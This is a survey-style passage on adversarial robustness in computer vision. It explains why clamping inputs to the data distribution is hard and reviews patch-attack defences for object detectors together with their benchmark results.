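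Stutz and colleagues reply to the objection by arguing that mistakes on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind a classifier makes on new data with no attacker involved. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, the error rate on new images and the success rate of attacks confined to the manifold both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. If this holds more widely, clamping would complement better training by removing the mistakes that more data does not fix. The link between errors on new images and attacks confined to the manifold was weaker for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, where the generative model produced less realistic errors.

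They also trained classifiers on the misclassified images they found on the manifold. This lowered the error rate on new images, most clearly when there were few training images and the manifold was known exactly. The benefit shrank when they had to approximate a more complicated manifold.

The reply explains where the remaining mistakes come from, but they can still do harm. Ordinary accuracy is an average over typical inputs, while an attacker needs only one mistake near a particular input. The network on the two spheres had an error rate too small to measure with 20 million points, yet a search found mistakes near typical points. A normal test set of 10,000 images could not reveal errors that rare. Ideal clamping would make the problem much smaller, but developers would still need a classifier that is reliable on the worst in-distribution input an attacker can reach.

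### When a small change really alters the class

Even a perfect classifier can be marked wrong when the classes are too close together. Stutz and colleagues give the example of an attacker slightly changing a handwritten 5 so that it is more likely to be a 6. If the new image is in-distribution, the preprocessor leaves it alone and a perfect classifier calls it a 6. That is correct for the altered image, but it counts as a failure under the usual definition of robust accuracy because the original was a 5. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image on the manifold as adversarial only if its original class is still the most probable. Zhang and colleagues likewise compare the classifier's answer with the correct class of the altered image.

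Clamping can also make such a change larger. Suppose the attacker moves a 5 partway towards a 6 and stops at an image that a person would still read as a 5. If the closest in-distribution image is a 6, the preprocessor replaces the input with that 6, and the classifier gives the wrong answer to an image it might have classified correctly without the preprocessor. This happened to the cat at 0.6 in the example on the line. An attacker with a budget of ε can therefore produce a change of up to 2ε.

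Malinin and Gales argue that attacks on the manifold are impossible to avoid entirely, because some images of one class lie very close to images of another and no model can do better than the ambiguity in the data allows. How often this matters depends on the attacker's budget. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are almost seven times the usual budget apart, so an attacker within that budget cannot turn one training image into another of a different class. A patch attack has no such limit on pixel values. An attacker could replace the optimised sticker that Brown and colleagues printed with a realistic picture of a toaster standing next to the banana. An ordinary camera could have recorded that scene, so an ideal preprocessor would leave it unchanged, and "toaster" would be a reasonable answer.

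## Why is the nearest in-distribution input hard to find?

Nobody has built the ideal preprocessor for photographs. Feng and colleagues say this is because the distance v and the constraint c are hard to choose, and they think an exact description of the data distribution is a long way off. Even with good choices of v and c, developers would still have to learn c from a limited number of examples and then search an enormous space for the closest input that satisfies it.

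### Where in-distribution ends

On the circle, "in-distribution" can mean "in the support", but this definition fails for most models of real data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density models usually assign nonzero density to every possible input, and that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data has the same effect. Every input is then in the support, so projecting an input onto the support would not change it.

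The usual solution is to treat a set that holds most of the probability, such as 95%, as in-distribution, but infinitely many sets do. For the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability. So do the set of all numbers above −1.645 and the set of all numbers more than 0.063 from zero. Clamping 3 to the interval gives 1.96, but clamping it to either of the other sets leaves it unchanged because they already contain it.

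Most methods choose among these sets with a density threshold, which gives the interval for the bell curve. In many dimensions, a threshold can include inputs that look unlike the samples. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a uniformly grey picture. Each sample is the grey picture plus independent random noise in every pixel. The grey picture has the highest density, but the samples never look like it.

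A picture the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3072 values. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average ℓ2 distance of a sample from the grey picture is close to σ√3072, or 55σ, and nearly all samples are between 53σ and 58σ away. The density at the grey picture is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at 55σ, but the region around the grey picture has so little volume that practically no sample falls there.

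A density threshold that keeps 95% of the samples therefore also accepts the grey picture. The typical set, which contains the inputs whose log density is close to the samples' average, excludes it. Here, that set is a thin shell about 55σ from the centre. *SCOPED* (2025) defines out-of-distribution inputs as those that are not typical, with a cutoff calibrated on in-distribution data. Under this definition, clamping would turn the grey picture into noise, but the choice of noise would be arbitrary because every point on the shell's inner edge is equally close to the picture.

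Typicality has its own weakness, because it checks only one number for a single input. A photograph of a cat with the right amount of contrast is also 55σ from the grey picture, so it passes even though this distribution would almost never produce a cat.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Thresholds and typical sets both rely on density, which changes when someone expresses the same data in different coordinates. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so the density is 1.6 at x = 0.8 and 0.4 at x = 0.2. Now record each value as w = x⁴ instead. This loses no information, since anyone can recover x from w. To get the new density, divide the old one by the amount of local stretching, which is 4x³:

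density of w = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²).

The point that was x = 0.8 now has density 0.78, and the point that was x = 0.2 has density 12.5, so their ranking has reversed. With w = x², every point would have density 1, and no density threshold could separate them.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that a change of coordinates can produce almost any density ranking. They construct an invertible change to a single coordinate that makes the density equal to any chosen continuous score, provided the score stays above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input without changing the overall distribution. Even a perfect density model therefore cannot identify abnormal inputs without a further assumption about the coordinates.

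They also give an example in ordinary colour values. Almost all the pixels in their image are black or nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a tiny range of colours and the black ones a range a thousand times larger, so their densities are equal. Density thresholds and typical sets therefore both reject only the dark grey, which is hard to tell from black, whereas a person would pick out the white pixels as odd.

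Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a density test. But pixel values come from sensors, image processing and downsampling, which nobody designed to make density match what people find natural. One remedy is to divide the density of the data by the density of a second distribution that represents abnormal inputs. A change of coordinates scales both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Choosing the second distribution requires a guess about what abnormal inputs look like, and an attacker can choose inputs that do not fit the guess.

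Changing coordinates does not change which inputs are in the support, because the support is transformed along with the data. A constraint that tested exactly for membership of the support would therefore avoid the problem, but it would exclude nothing when the density is positive everywhere.

### Pixel distance and meaning

The distance v raises a similar difficulty. If a picture of 32 by 32 pixels is black on the left half and white on the right, a person would hardly notice the boundary moving one pixel to the right. But this turns 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 colour values change by the full range. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 perturbations, and the ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8. Some CIFAR-10 images with different labels are much closer together than that in ℓ∞ distance, so a shifted copy of a picture can be further from the original than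 a picture of something else is.

This does little harm if c is exact and the perturbation is small, because the original is then a nearby candidate and the 2ε argument holds whatever the pictures show. But if c wrongly rejects the original, a slightly shifted version that c accepts may be far away in pixel distance, and the closest accepted picture may belong to another class.

Patch attacks are harder still. Suppose a sticker with a toaster-like pattern covers part of a table. The smallest change in ℓ2 distance that makes the scene plausible may be to turn the sticker into a realistic toaster, because restoring the table behind it could require changing many more pixel values by large amounts.

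Developers could compare two pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them instead of by their pixels, since features often change less when a picture is shifted. But attackers can manipulate features too, as GeoDetect found with CLIP. Measured by features, an attacked image could be far from its original even though its pixels had hardly changed, and a different in-distribution image could be closer.

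### Too few examples

Whatever criterion developers choose, they have to estimate the set of in-distribution inputs from examples, and the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Salvatore and colleagues give two estimates of the dimension of a CIFAR-10 class, 10 and 20. A grid with ten positions in each direction would need 10¹⁰ images at the lower estimate and 10²⁰ at the higher. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough for a grid with about 2.3 positions per direction in 10 dimensions, or 1.5 in 20. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of images needed by about a thousand in 10 dimensions and a million in 20.

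The examples do not determine the shape of the surface between them. It might continue smoothly from one photograph to the next, bend, or stop, so any method has to make an assumption, usually that the surface is smooth. Attackers operate at the scale of the gaps between examples. On the inner sphere in Gilmer and colleagues' dataset, misclassified points lay much closer to typical points than the sampled points lay to one another.

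Rare inputs cause another kind of error. Suppose 10% of natural photographs belong to 100,000 unusual kinds, each with a probability of one in a million. A training set of 50,000 photographs would contain no example of about 95% of these kinds, so about 9.5% of new photographs would be of a kind absent from the training set. A strict c would reject many of these photographs, and the preprocessor would alter natural inputs. A looser c would accept more of them, but also more of the inputs an attacker might create.

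### Searching for the closest point

Even with an exact c and a suitable v, developers would still need to find the closest accepted input. This is fairly easy when the accepted set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A program can then reduce the distance step by step, and wherever it can no longer do so, it has found the closest accepted input.

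Natural images do not form a convex set. The halfway point between two photographs is a double exposure, which is rarely a natural image. Even on a simple curve, a search for the nearest point can stop in the wrong place. For example, on an ellipse four units wide and two high, centred on the origin, the closest point to (0, 0.5) is the top, (0, 1), at a distance of 0.5. But a search that starts near the bottom and moves along the curve will stop at (0, −1), at a distance of 1.5, because all the neighbouring points are further away. An attacker who knows where the search starts can look for inputs that make it stop at the wrong point.

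In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) studied this search in neural generators, which are networks that turn a short list of numbers, the code, into an image. Clamping onto a generator's images means finding the code whose image is closest to the input. They proved that for a four-layer network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, it is NP-complete to decide whether any code produces a given output exactly, even if the output is only two numbers. A fast method that always worked would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

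For a generator, the test c checks whether the input is one of the generator's possible outputs. This problem is NP-complete, so even checking whether an input needs clamping can be infeasible. Clamping is at least as hard, because finding the closest output also shows whether its distance from the input is zero.

These are worst-case results, and some networks are much easier to invert. Lei and colleagues showed that linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints, can invert a single layer efficiently. Networks of any depth are also easy to invert, with high probability, if their weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) gives conditions under which only one code fits an image, and these also cover networks without random weights. Clamping does not need a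 unique code, because two codes that produce the same image are equally good.

The guarantee for random networks assumes that the image is an exact output of the generator, which an attacked image normally is not. Lei and colleagues also proved bounds for noisy images, but the bound on the error in the code can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In practice, researchers use gradient descent, which has no such guarantee for a trained generator. Lei and colleagues reported that finding the code for one handwritten digit took several minutes on average, sometimes with several restarts.

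### Jumps between equally close points

Even with an exact search, the preprocessor could send two nearby inputs to distant outputs. Projecting two inputs onto a convex set never increases the ℓ2 distance between them, but projecting them onto a curved or split set can increase it greatly. For example, projection onto the circle of radius 1 centred at the origin sends (0.01, 0) to (1, 0) and (−0.01, 0) to (−1, 0), so inputs 0.02 apart become outputs 2 apart. This happens because the origin, which lies between the two inputs, is equally close to every point on the circle. The problem is general, because by a classical theorem, every closed set that is not convex has some point with more than one closest point in the set.

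Standard neural networks cannot reproduce these jumps because they are continuous functions. Another theorem shows that no continuous function can map the whole disc inside the circle onto the circle while leaving points on the circle unchanged. A network that left in-distribution inputs unchanged would therefore return an out-of-distribution output for some point in the disc.

How much this helps an attacker depends on the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can't get closer to the origin than 0.8, so the projection enlarges small changes by at most a factor of 1.25. For real images, nobody knows how far the jumps are from the data. They are closer where the data manifold bends sharply or where two parts of it come near each other.

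If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a jump within the budget cannot change the true class, but it can still replace one picture of a dog with a quite different one. The attack succeeds if the base classifier gets either picture wrong. Jumps also make gradients less useful for finding attacks, so a weak test could make the preprocessor look more robust than it is.

### What an unlimited search could achieve

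Tramèr's reduction turns a robust detector into a classifier robust at half the distance, but it does not account for the computation this search requires. Its clamping step is slightly easier than finding the nearest in-distribution input, because it can use any input within range that the detector accepts.

Tramèr compares the method to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets 001 knows that something went wrong, and choosing the nearest valid message, 000, corrects a single error. The receiver can also detect two errors, since they never turn one valid message into the other, but choosing the nearest valid message would then give the wrong answer. Similarly, a detector can catch perturbations up to about twice as large as those clamping can correct.

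A receiver with two valid messages can check both, but an image has far more candidates. If a detector is robust at 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255 in either direction, which allows nine settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, or 9³⁰⁷² candidate images. That number has more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods avoid checking every candidate, but when the detector is a neural network, the search is a non-convex problem that Tramèr describes as intractable.

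The reduction needs no extra training data, however, because it uses a finished detector and adds computation only when an input arrives. Tramèr's evidence suggests that data are the main constraint, so spending more computing time on each input may not be enough to obtain robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for one artificial task, robust classification needs more examples than standard classification, no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images, but the best classifier of 2021 without extra data reached only about 79% on new images, even with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

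There is also evidence that extra computation can help the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs generative tasks where a defender who keeps computing after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with similar resources. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and tasks designed for the purpose, so it does not show that a longer search would protect an image classifier.

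### Detectors are vulnerable too

If c is an out-of-distribution detector, attackers can target both it and the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed all ten of the adversarial-input detectors it examined. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The detectors' designers had wrongly thought that certain features were inherent in adversarial images.

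Recent detectors still have this weakness. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked detectors both by altering CIFAR-10 images so that the detector would reject them and by altering images from other datasets so that it would accept them. In a clamping defence, the first error would make the preprocessor alter a normal input, and the second would let an abnormal one through unchanged.

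They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random in-distribution input as more normal than a random out-of-distribution one. Perfect detection gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. At a budget of 8/255, three common detection scores fell to between 21% and 28% under the first attack. Under the second, they fell to between 3% and 4%, which means the scores almost always ranked the altered images from other datasets as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images.

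Stoica and colleagues then built a sturdier detector. It adds random noise to 25 copies of the input, takes the median score, and gives a bonus to inputs whose score is both high and stable. Versions based on four different scores reached 51% to 59% under the same attacks, which is a large improvement but only slightly better than guessing. More noise also made the detector worse on unaltered images, as their results for one version show:

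| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC with no attack | AUROC when the attack makes normal inputs look abnormal | AUROC when the attack makes abnormal inputs look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

These attacks targeted the underlying score, not the complete detector. Stoica and colleagues also tried an EOT attack on the complete detector at a smaller budget and found it weaker. However, a better adaptive attack might lower the figures further.

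Detectors often miss adversarial images even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) ran ten attacks against four ImageNet classifiers and tested whether 15 existing detectors could distinguish the attacked images from clean ones. AUROC, averaged over the attacks, ranged from 47% to 71% across detectors and classifiers. The paper's own detector, which combines three signals, reached 62% to 72%, but the paper states that it does not withstand an attacker who targets it directly.

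Evading a detector can remove most of an attack's effect. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studied attacks on robots that predict future video frames before acting. The attacks corrupt those predictions. A detector that checked whether the predictions stayed on the model's learned manifold separated clean from attacked cases almost perfectly. When the attacker also optimised against the detector, the detector's performance fell below chance, but the measured corruption also fell, from 0.279 to 0.064. In that setting, part of the damage is that the predictions leave the manifold, so keeping them on it weakens the attack. An attacker who wants a wrong label from an image classifier has no such constraint, because the classifier may also misclassify images on the manifold.

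## Can a set of constraints stand in for the data distribution?

A short list of tests can block the easiest attacks, but it cannot replace the data distribution, because an input can pass every test and still be unnatural. In a driving simulator, three hand-written tests by Feng and colleagues recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that an object detector lost to the strongest patch attack they tried. Newer defences learn to find patches and often repaint them, but many still miss patches that look like ordinary pictures.

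### What the tests leave to the attacker

The constraint set K consists of every input u for which the tests c₁(u), c₂(u), …, cₖ(u) all equal 0. If every natural input passes all the tests, K contains the whole data distribution, and clamping to K leaves natural inputs unchanged. But K also contains other inputs. After exact clamping, the base classifier always receives a member of K, so the attack succeeds if the attacker can reach a member of K that the classifier gets wrong.

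In the earlier example of the circle of radius 1, if the only tests are that each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, K is a square around the circle. Clamping (1.2, 0.5) to the square gives (1, 0.5), which is 0.118 outside the circle. Two more tests, that the sum and the difference of the coordinates lie between −√2 and √2, cut the corners off the square and leave an octagon. The closest point is now (1, 0.414), which is 0.082 outside the circle.

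The choice of tests matters more than their number. More straight cuts would bring K closer to the filled disc but could never exclude the centre, because any straight cut that removes the centre also removes part of the circle. A single test requiring the point to be at least 0.9 from the centre removes most of the disc.

The 2ε bound still holds for clamping to K, since it only requires the original input to pass the tests. But the bound no longer ensures that the classifier's label stays the same, because K may contain meaningless images close to a photograph of a cat, and the classifier may label some of them "dog".

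### Three tests for patches

Optimised patches tend to be busy and brightly coloured, and Feng and colleagues wrote one test for fine detail and two for colour.

The first test checks the fine detail in a small window of the image against a depth map, which records how far each point in the scene is from the camera. It measures that detail with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Fine detail is normal in distant foliage, for example, but suspicious on a nearby flat surface. The preprocessor blacks out pixels that fail the test.

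Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, and saturation is its vividness. The second test counts the hues in a window, and the preprocessor blacks out pixels where there are too many hues and the colours are highly saturated. The saturation requirement prevents many false alarms, reducing the number of pixels changed in an average training image from about 1,320 to fewer than 50.

**Rare colours.** The third test divides all possible colours into 4,096 bins and treats 1,362 of them as valid. The preprocessor moves any other colour to the nearest valid one.

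Only the rare-colour rule searches for the nearest valid value, as the ideal preprocessor would. It handles one pixel at a time, so it cannot check whether the pixels together form a plausible scene. The other two rules substitute black regardless of which acceptable value is closest. A black block on the side of a car may pass the tests, but an ordinary camera would rarely record one.

The rare-colour rule also generalised poorly. It changed an average of 286 pixels per natural training image but 4,798 per natural test image, almost 17 times as many. A list of colours drawn from a limited set of scenes will wrongly reject some colours in new scenes.

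### Results in the driving simulator

Feng and colleagues tested the rules on 165 validation images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score.

They measured its performance by mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct here if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the proportion of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the proportion of real objects it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is its average over the classes.

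Feng and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. Both clear a cross through the middle of the patch to get past tests that examine one window at a time. The greyscale attack also removes the patch's colour whenever a colour test is active. The clamping attack keeps the colour but, after each step, moves the patch's pixels to values that the active colour tests accept.

| Tests in use | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Greyscale attack | Clamping attack |
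|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.67% | 19.33% | – | – |
| Fine detail | 44.67% | 33.67% | 31.33% | 18.33% |
| Fine detail and hue | 44.67% | 44.33% | 36.67% | 44.67% |
| All three | 44.67% | 44.33% | 38.00% | 43.33% |

Without a defence, the patches mostly made the detector report objects that were not there. False boxes rose from 0.81 to 7.2 per image, while the share of real objects found hardly changed. With all three tests, the greyscale attack still produced 3.3 false boxes per image.

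Against the clamping attack, the fine-detail test alone gave an mAP of 18.33%, slightly lower than with no defence. Most of the improvement came from adding the hue test. The rare-colour rule then raised the worst result by only 1.33 points, although it changed thousands of natural pixels.

The clamping attack's weak results against the colour tests probably reflect a poor search. A grey patch has no saturated colours, so the clamping attack should have been able to find one, yet the greyscale attack did far more damage. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that better adaptive attacks may exist. An attacker could include the tests in the loss, instead of correcting the pixels after each step, or could run the attack for longer. Clearing a few carefully chosen spots, rather than a whole cross, might also get past the window tests while weakening the attack less. The 38.00% is therefore an upper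 bound that better attacks may lower.

The setting was also favourable, because a simulator can supply an exact depth map, whereas a real car has to measure or estimate one. Feng and colleagues also tried a fourth test, which checked whether an object's size was plausible for its distance. It raised mAP and reduced false boxes, but the detector found fewer real objects, which they attributed to small boxes in the data that did not correspond to any object. They hope programs will one day discover such tests automatically, but say it is unclear how. They expect developers would need different tests for faint changes to the whole image.

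### From hand-written rules to learned patch detectors

In December 2024 Feng, Jha and Prakash, with two new co-authors, revised the paper and retitled it *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*. The revision concerns defences that train a patch segmenter, a model that marks the pixels of a patch so that a preprocessor can remove them. They describe these defences in a common framework called OODSmoother, which led them to a new adaptive attack that breaks existing defences. They argue that trained segmenters struggle to learn semantic priors, or expectations about what belongs in a scene, and their own defence, SemPrior, supplies these explicitly. SemPrior gives gains of up to 40% alone and up to 60% when combined with existing defences.

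*Segment and Complete* (2022) introduced SAC, an early patch segmenter. SAC reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17% on APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. *PatchZero* (2023) also marks patch pixels, then replaces them with average pixel values. It relies on patches being highly textured and looking different from natural images.

A patch doesn't have to look like that. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained both segmenters on patches in CARLA, the simulator that Feng and colleagues used. In the paper's examples, the segmenters removed noisy patches perfectly but missed a camouflage pattern that resembled the surroundings.

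Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran the broadest comparison. They tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors, using 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. Most of the attacks tried to hide people from the detector. The table gives average precision for people, for six of the defences:

| Defence | What it looks for | No patch | With patches, average | With patches, lowest |
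|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.70% | 30.74% | – |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually varied pixel values | 87.86% | 58.85% | 18.96% |
| SAC | Patches like those it was trained on | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| PAD | Areas that do not match their surroundings | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% |
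| DIFFender | Patches found with a diffusion model | 86.55% | 56.23% | 11.98% |

LGS, the defence closest to a hand-written rule, did better on average than SAC, which was trained on patches. However, the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) explains that this LGS was modified. The original only smooths suspicious areas, which has little effect because most attacks already favour smooth patches, so Zheng and colleagues had it mask those areas instead. They also reconstructed DIFFender from incomplete code, so its results may be too low.

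PAD tests whether an area's content is unrelated to its surroundings and whether its visual characteristics differ from theirs, then combines the scores. The supplement to *PAD* (2024) evaluates each test alone and both together on APRICOT. With the detector Faster R-CNN, the attack success rate was 3.03% with the first test, 4.54% with the second and 2.27% with both. With YOLOv3, the first test alone stopped every attack, while the combination let 0.60% through. Adding a test can therefore weaken a defence that combines scores instead of requiring an input to pass every test.

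### Patches that look natural

Two attacks in the benchmark used generative models to make patches that looked like pictures of dogs. Against these, SAC changed average precision by only −0.01 and 0.19 points. PAD and NutNet raised it by 7 to 13 points, compared with 28 to 38 against three conventional attacks. There was also less precision to recover, since average precision with no defence was still above 70% under the dog patches but between 34% and 44% under the conventional ones.

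Earlier work had attributed such failures to high frequencies, arguing that the fine detail in natural-looking patches blends in with the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies of conventional and natural-looking patches and found little difference. They then measured the distance between sets of images using statistics of features extracted by a neural network. The conventional patches were similar to one another, and the natural-looking ones were further away. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lies in the data distribution. A fine-detail test like the one in CARLA would therefore have trouble singling out natural-looking patches.

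These defences had largely learned the distribution of the patches in their training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained three of them on the new, more varied collection, which improved average precision by about 15 points. Against one kind of patch left out of the retraining, SAC rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, while another defence, Adyolo, rose only from 18.29% to 22.36%. A larger training set covers more attacks, but an attacker can still invent a patch unlike any in it.

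Researchers disagree about how much strength a patch loses by looking natural. Wang, Ni and colleagues found in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* that natural-looking patches were among the strongest. With no defence, patches from the same two dog-patch methods reduced YOLOv3's mAP to about 23%. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because each team trained its own patches and tested a different set of detectors. The disagreement matters for any constraint set because, if looking natural makes a patch much weaker, a test can help even when the attacker's patch passes it.

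### Adaptive attacks on patch defences

A learned patch detector also gives the attacker a second model to fool. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), the paper that introduced NutNet, makes this point about earlier defences. In the benchmark, adaptive attacks substantially bypassed many of the defences, including SAC.

A rule held up better when obeying it weakened the attacker's patch. An attacker could get past LGS by making the patch smoother. Jedi looks for highly varied pixel values, and Zheng and colleagues found that suppressing this variety weakened the patches, so the adaptive attack gained little. The CARLA results fit the same pattern, since the attacker could pass the fine-detail test without weakening the patch but had to use weaker patches to pass the colour tests.

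PAD also remained largely robust, but this is less reassuring because Zheng and colleagues could not pass gradients through its large segmentation model and instead optimised patches to match their surroundings. They also attribute part of DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. BPDA is designed for defences that block gradients, and EOT for defences that use randomness, so an attack that uses them might defeat PAD and DIFFender too.

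### Repainting the patch

Blacking out a patch stops its pattern from reaching the detector, but it can create a new problem. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, noticed that some detectors reported objects where PAD had left black areas. Their own defence fills suspicious areas with plausible content, which is closer to what an ideal preprocessor would do:

1. It lays a checkerboard over the image and has a diffusion model, a generative model trained on clean images, repaint the dark squares using the light ones as context. It then repaints the light squares in the same way, which gives a complete repainted copy.
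2. It measures how far each pixel's colour differs from the copy and blurs these differences to reduce noise.
3. It sorts the pixels into two groups, one with smaller differences and one with larger ones.
4. It replaces the pixels in the second group with those from the copy and leaves the rest alone.

The defence raised overall mAP from 68.6% to 89.3% against attacks that hide people, and from 93.9% to 95.1% on clean images. It also reduced the success rate of attacks that make the detector report a nonexistent object of any class from 42.4% to 24.8%. Step 3 almost always produces two groups, even when there is no patch, so the defence also alters clean images. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the replacement content is plausible.

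APEX, a defence by Wang and colleagues, first collects every area where the object detector has even low confidence that a person is present, since a patch usually lowers the detector's confidence without removing it completely. Within each area, it looks for blocks that have little statistical connection with their neighbours, and for abrupt changes at edges. A segmentation model then outlines the suspected patch, and another model repaints it.

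The two searches compensate for each other's errors. In a test with natural-looking patches, APEX found 67.8% of the patches, with a false-alarm rate of 11.5%. Without the edge search, it found 76.2%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 32.8%. Without the search for unrelated blocks, it found only 53.6%. mAP was highest with both searches, at 77.2%. Three adaptive attacks that Wang and colleagues designed against different stages of APEX made its results only slightly worse. APEX fails in very low light and when a patch is shaped like the detector's target object. It also takes about seven to nine seconds per image on one graphics processor, which is far too slow for a moving car.

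In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues propose SATED, a defence that uses a multimodal language model, which processes both images and text. The model is given a written description of what adversarial patches are like and checks whether each suspicious object belongs in the scene. It also writes the instruction for a second model that repaints the patch. One patch reduced the mAP of the detector YOLOv8n to 68.5%. Five earlier defences left it between 65.7% and 70.7%, while SATED raised it to 90.6%. This supports the argument in the 2024 revision that explicit knowledge about scenes helps. Jing and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, but they say only that it had almost no effect.

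They also found that detection scores can stay normal even when a defence seriously damages images. On images with flower-shaped patches, PAD wrongly removed a noticeable area in 87.5% of the images and NutNet in 99.7%, compared with 1.0% for SATED. Some of the removed areas contained faces or shop windows. Yet Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean images was 97.0% with PAD and 97.1% without it. The unchanged 44.67% in CARLA likewise does not show that the preprocessor left natural images unaltered.

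Studies differ on whether repainting is worth the effort. When Jing and colleagues replaced SATED's repainting with black pixels, mAP fell by 1.5 to 13.3 points, depending on the patch. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares black, grey and repainted areas across nine defences and finds little overall difference. The results probably differ because the filling matters only once a defence finds the patch accurately.

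Image repair does not stop every patch attack, even when the patch's location is known. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacked models that match infrared images with text. Image repair reduced the attack success rate from 94.33% to 45.33%, or to 24.67% when the repair program was given the patch's location. Testing a defence only against a fixed patch can also be misleading. In the same paper, adversarial training reduced the success rate to 15.33%, but it rose to 78.00% after the attacker optimised the patch again for the retrained model.

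### Compression, rounding and blurring

Some of the earliest preprocessors also clamp images to a constraint set, though their designers did not usually describe them that way. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each and rounds the resulting 64 numbers to multiples of fixed steps. Because the DCT, suitably scaled, preserves ℓ2 distances, JPEG returns the closest image whose DCT numbers are all multiples of the steps, apart from the effects of colour conversion and the final rounding of pixel values. This projection is a poor substitute for clamping to the data distribution, because the permitted images form a regular grid that includes random noise and excludes most natural photographs. JPEG therefore alters ordinary images and lets many unnatural ones through.

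Reducing the number of colours has the same two faults, and it can also enlarge the attacker's change. Suppose a preprocessor rounds every colour value to one of eight levels between 0 and 1, spaced 0.143 apart. It rounds 0.21 down to 0.143. If the attacker raises the value to 0.24, which is within the usual 8/255 budget, the preprocessor rounds it up to 0.286, so a change of 0.03 becomes a change of 0.143. If the values are spread evenly, about 44% of them are close enough to a rounding boundary for the attacker to do this.

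Blurring suppresses fine patterns. An idealised blur that deletes all patterns finer than a chosen limit is a projection onto images without such patterns, and it never increases the ℓ2 size of an attack. But the attacker can build the perturbation from coarser patterns, which the idealised blur leaves unchanged.

Researchers often call colour reduction and blurring "feature squeezing". They can stop attacks designed without them in mind, but in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that used JPEG compression and colour reduction among its operations. These methods do little against patches, even when the attack isn't adapted to them. On APRICOT, Jing and colleagues found that JPEG left the attack success rate unchanged at 7.97%, and smoothing lowered it only to 7.25%.

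### Exact rules for structured data

Some kinds of data follow rules that developers can state exactly. Suppose a system for detecting network intrusions describes each connection by its number of packets, total bytes and average packet size in bytes. The number of packets times the average size must equal the total bytes, and none of the three can be negative. A program can check these rules without any training data, and every correctly recorded connection passes.

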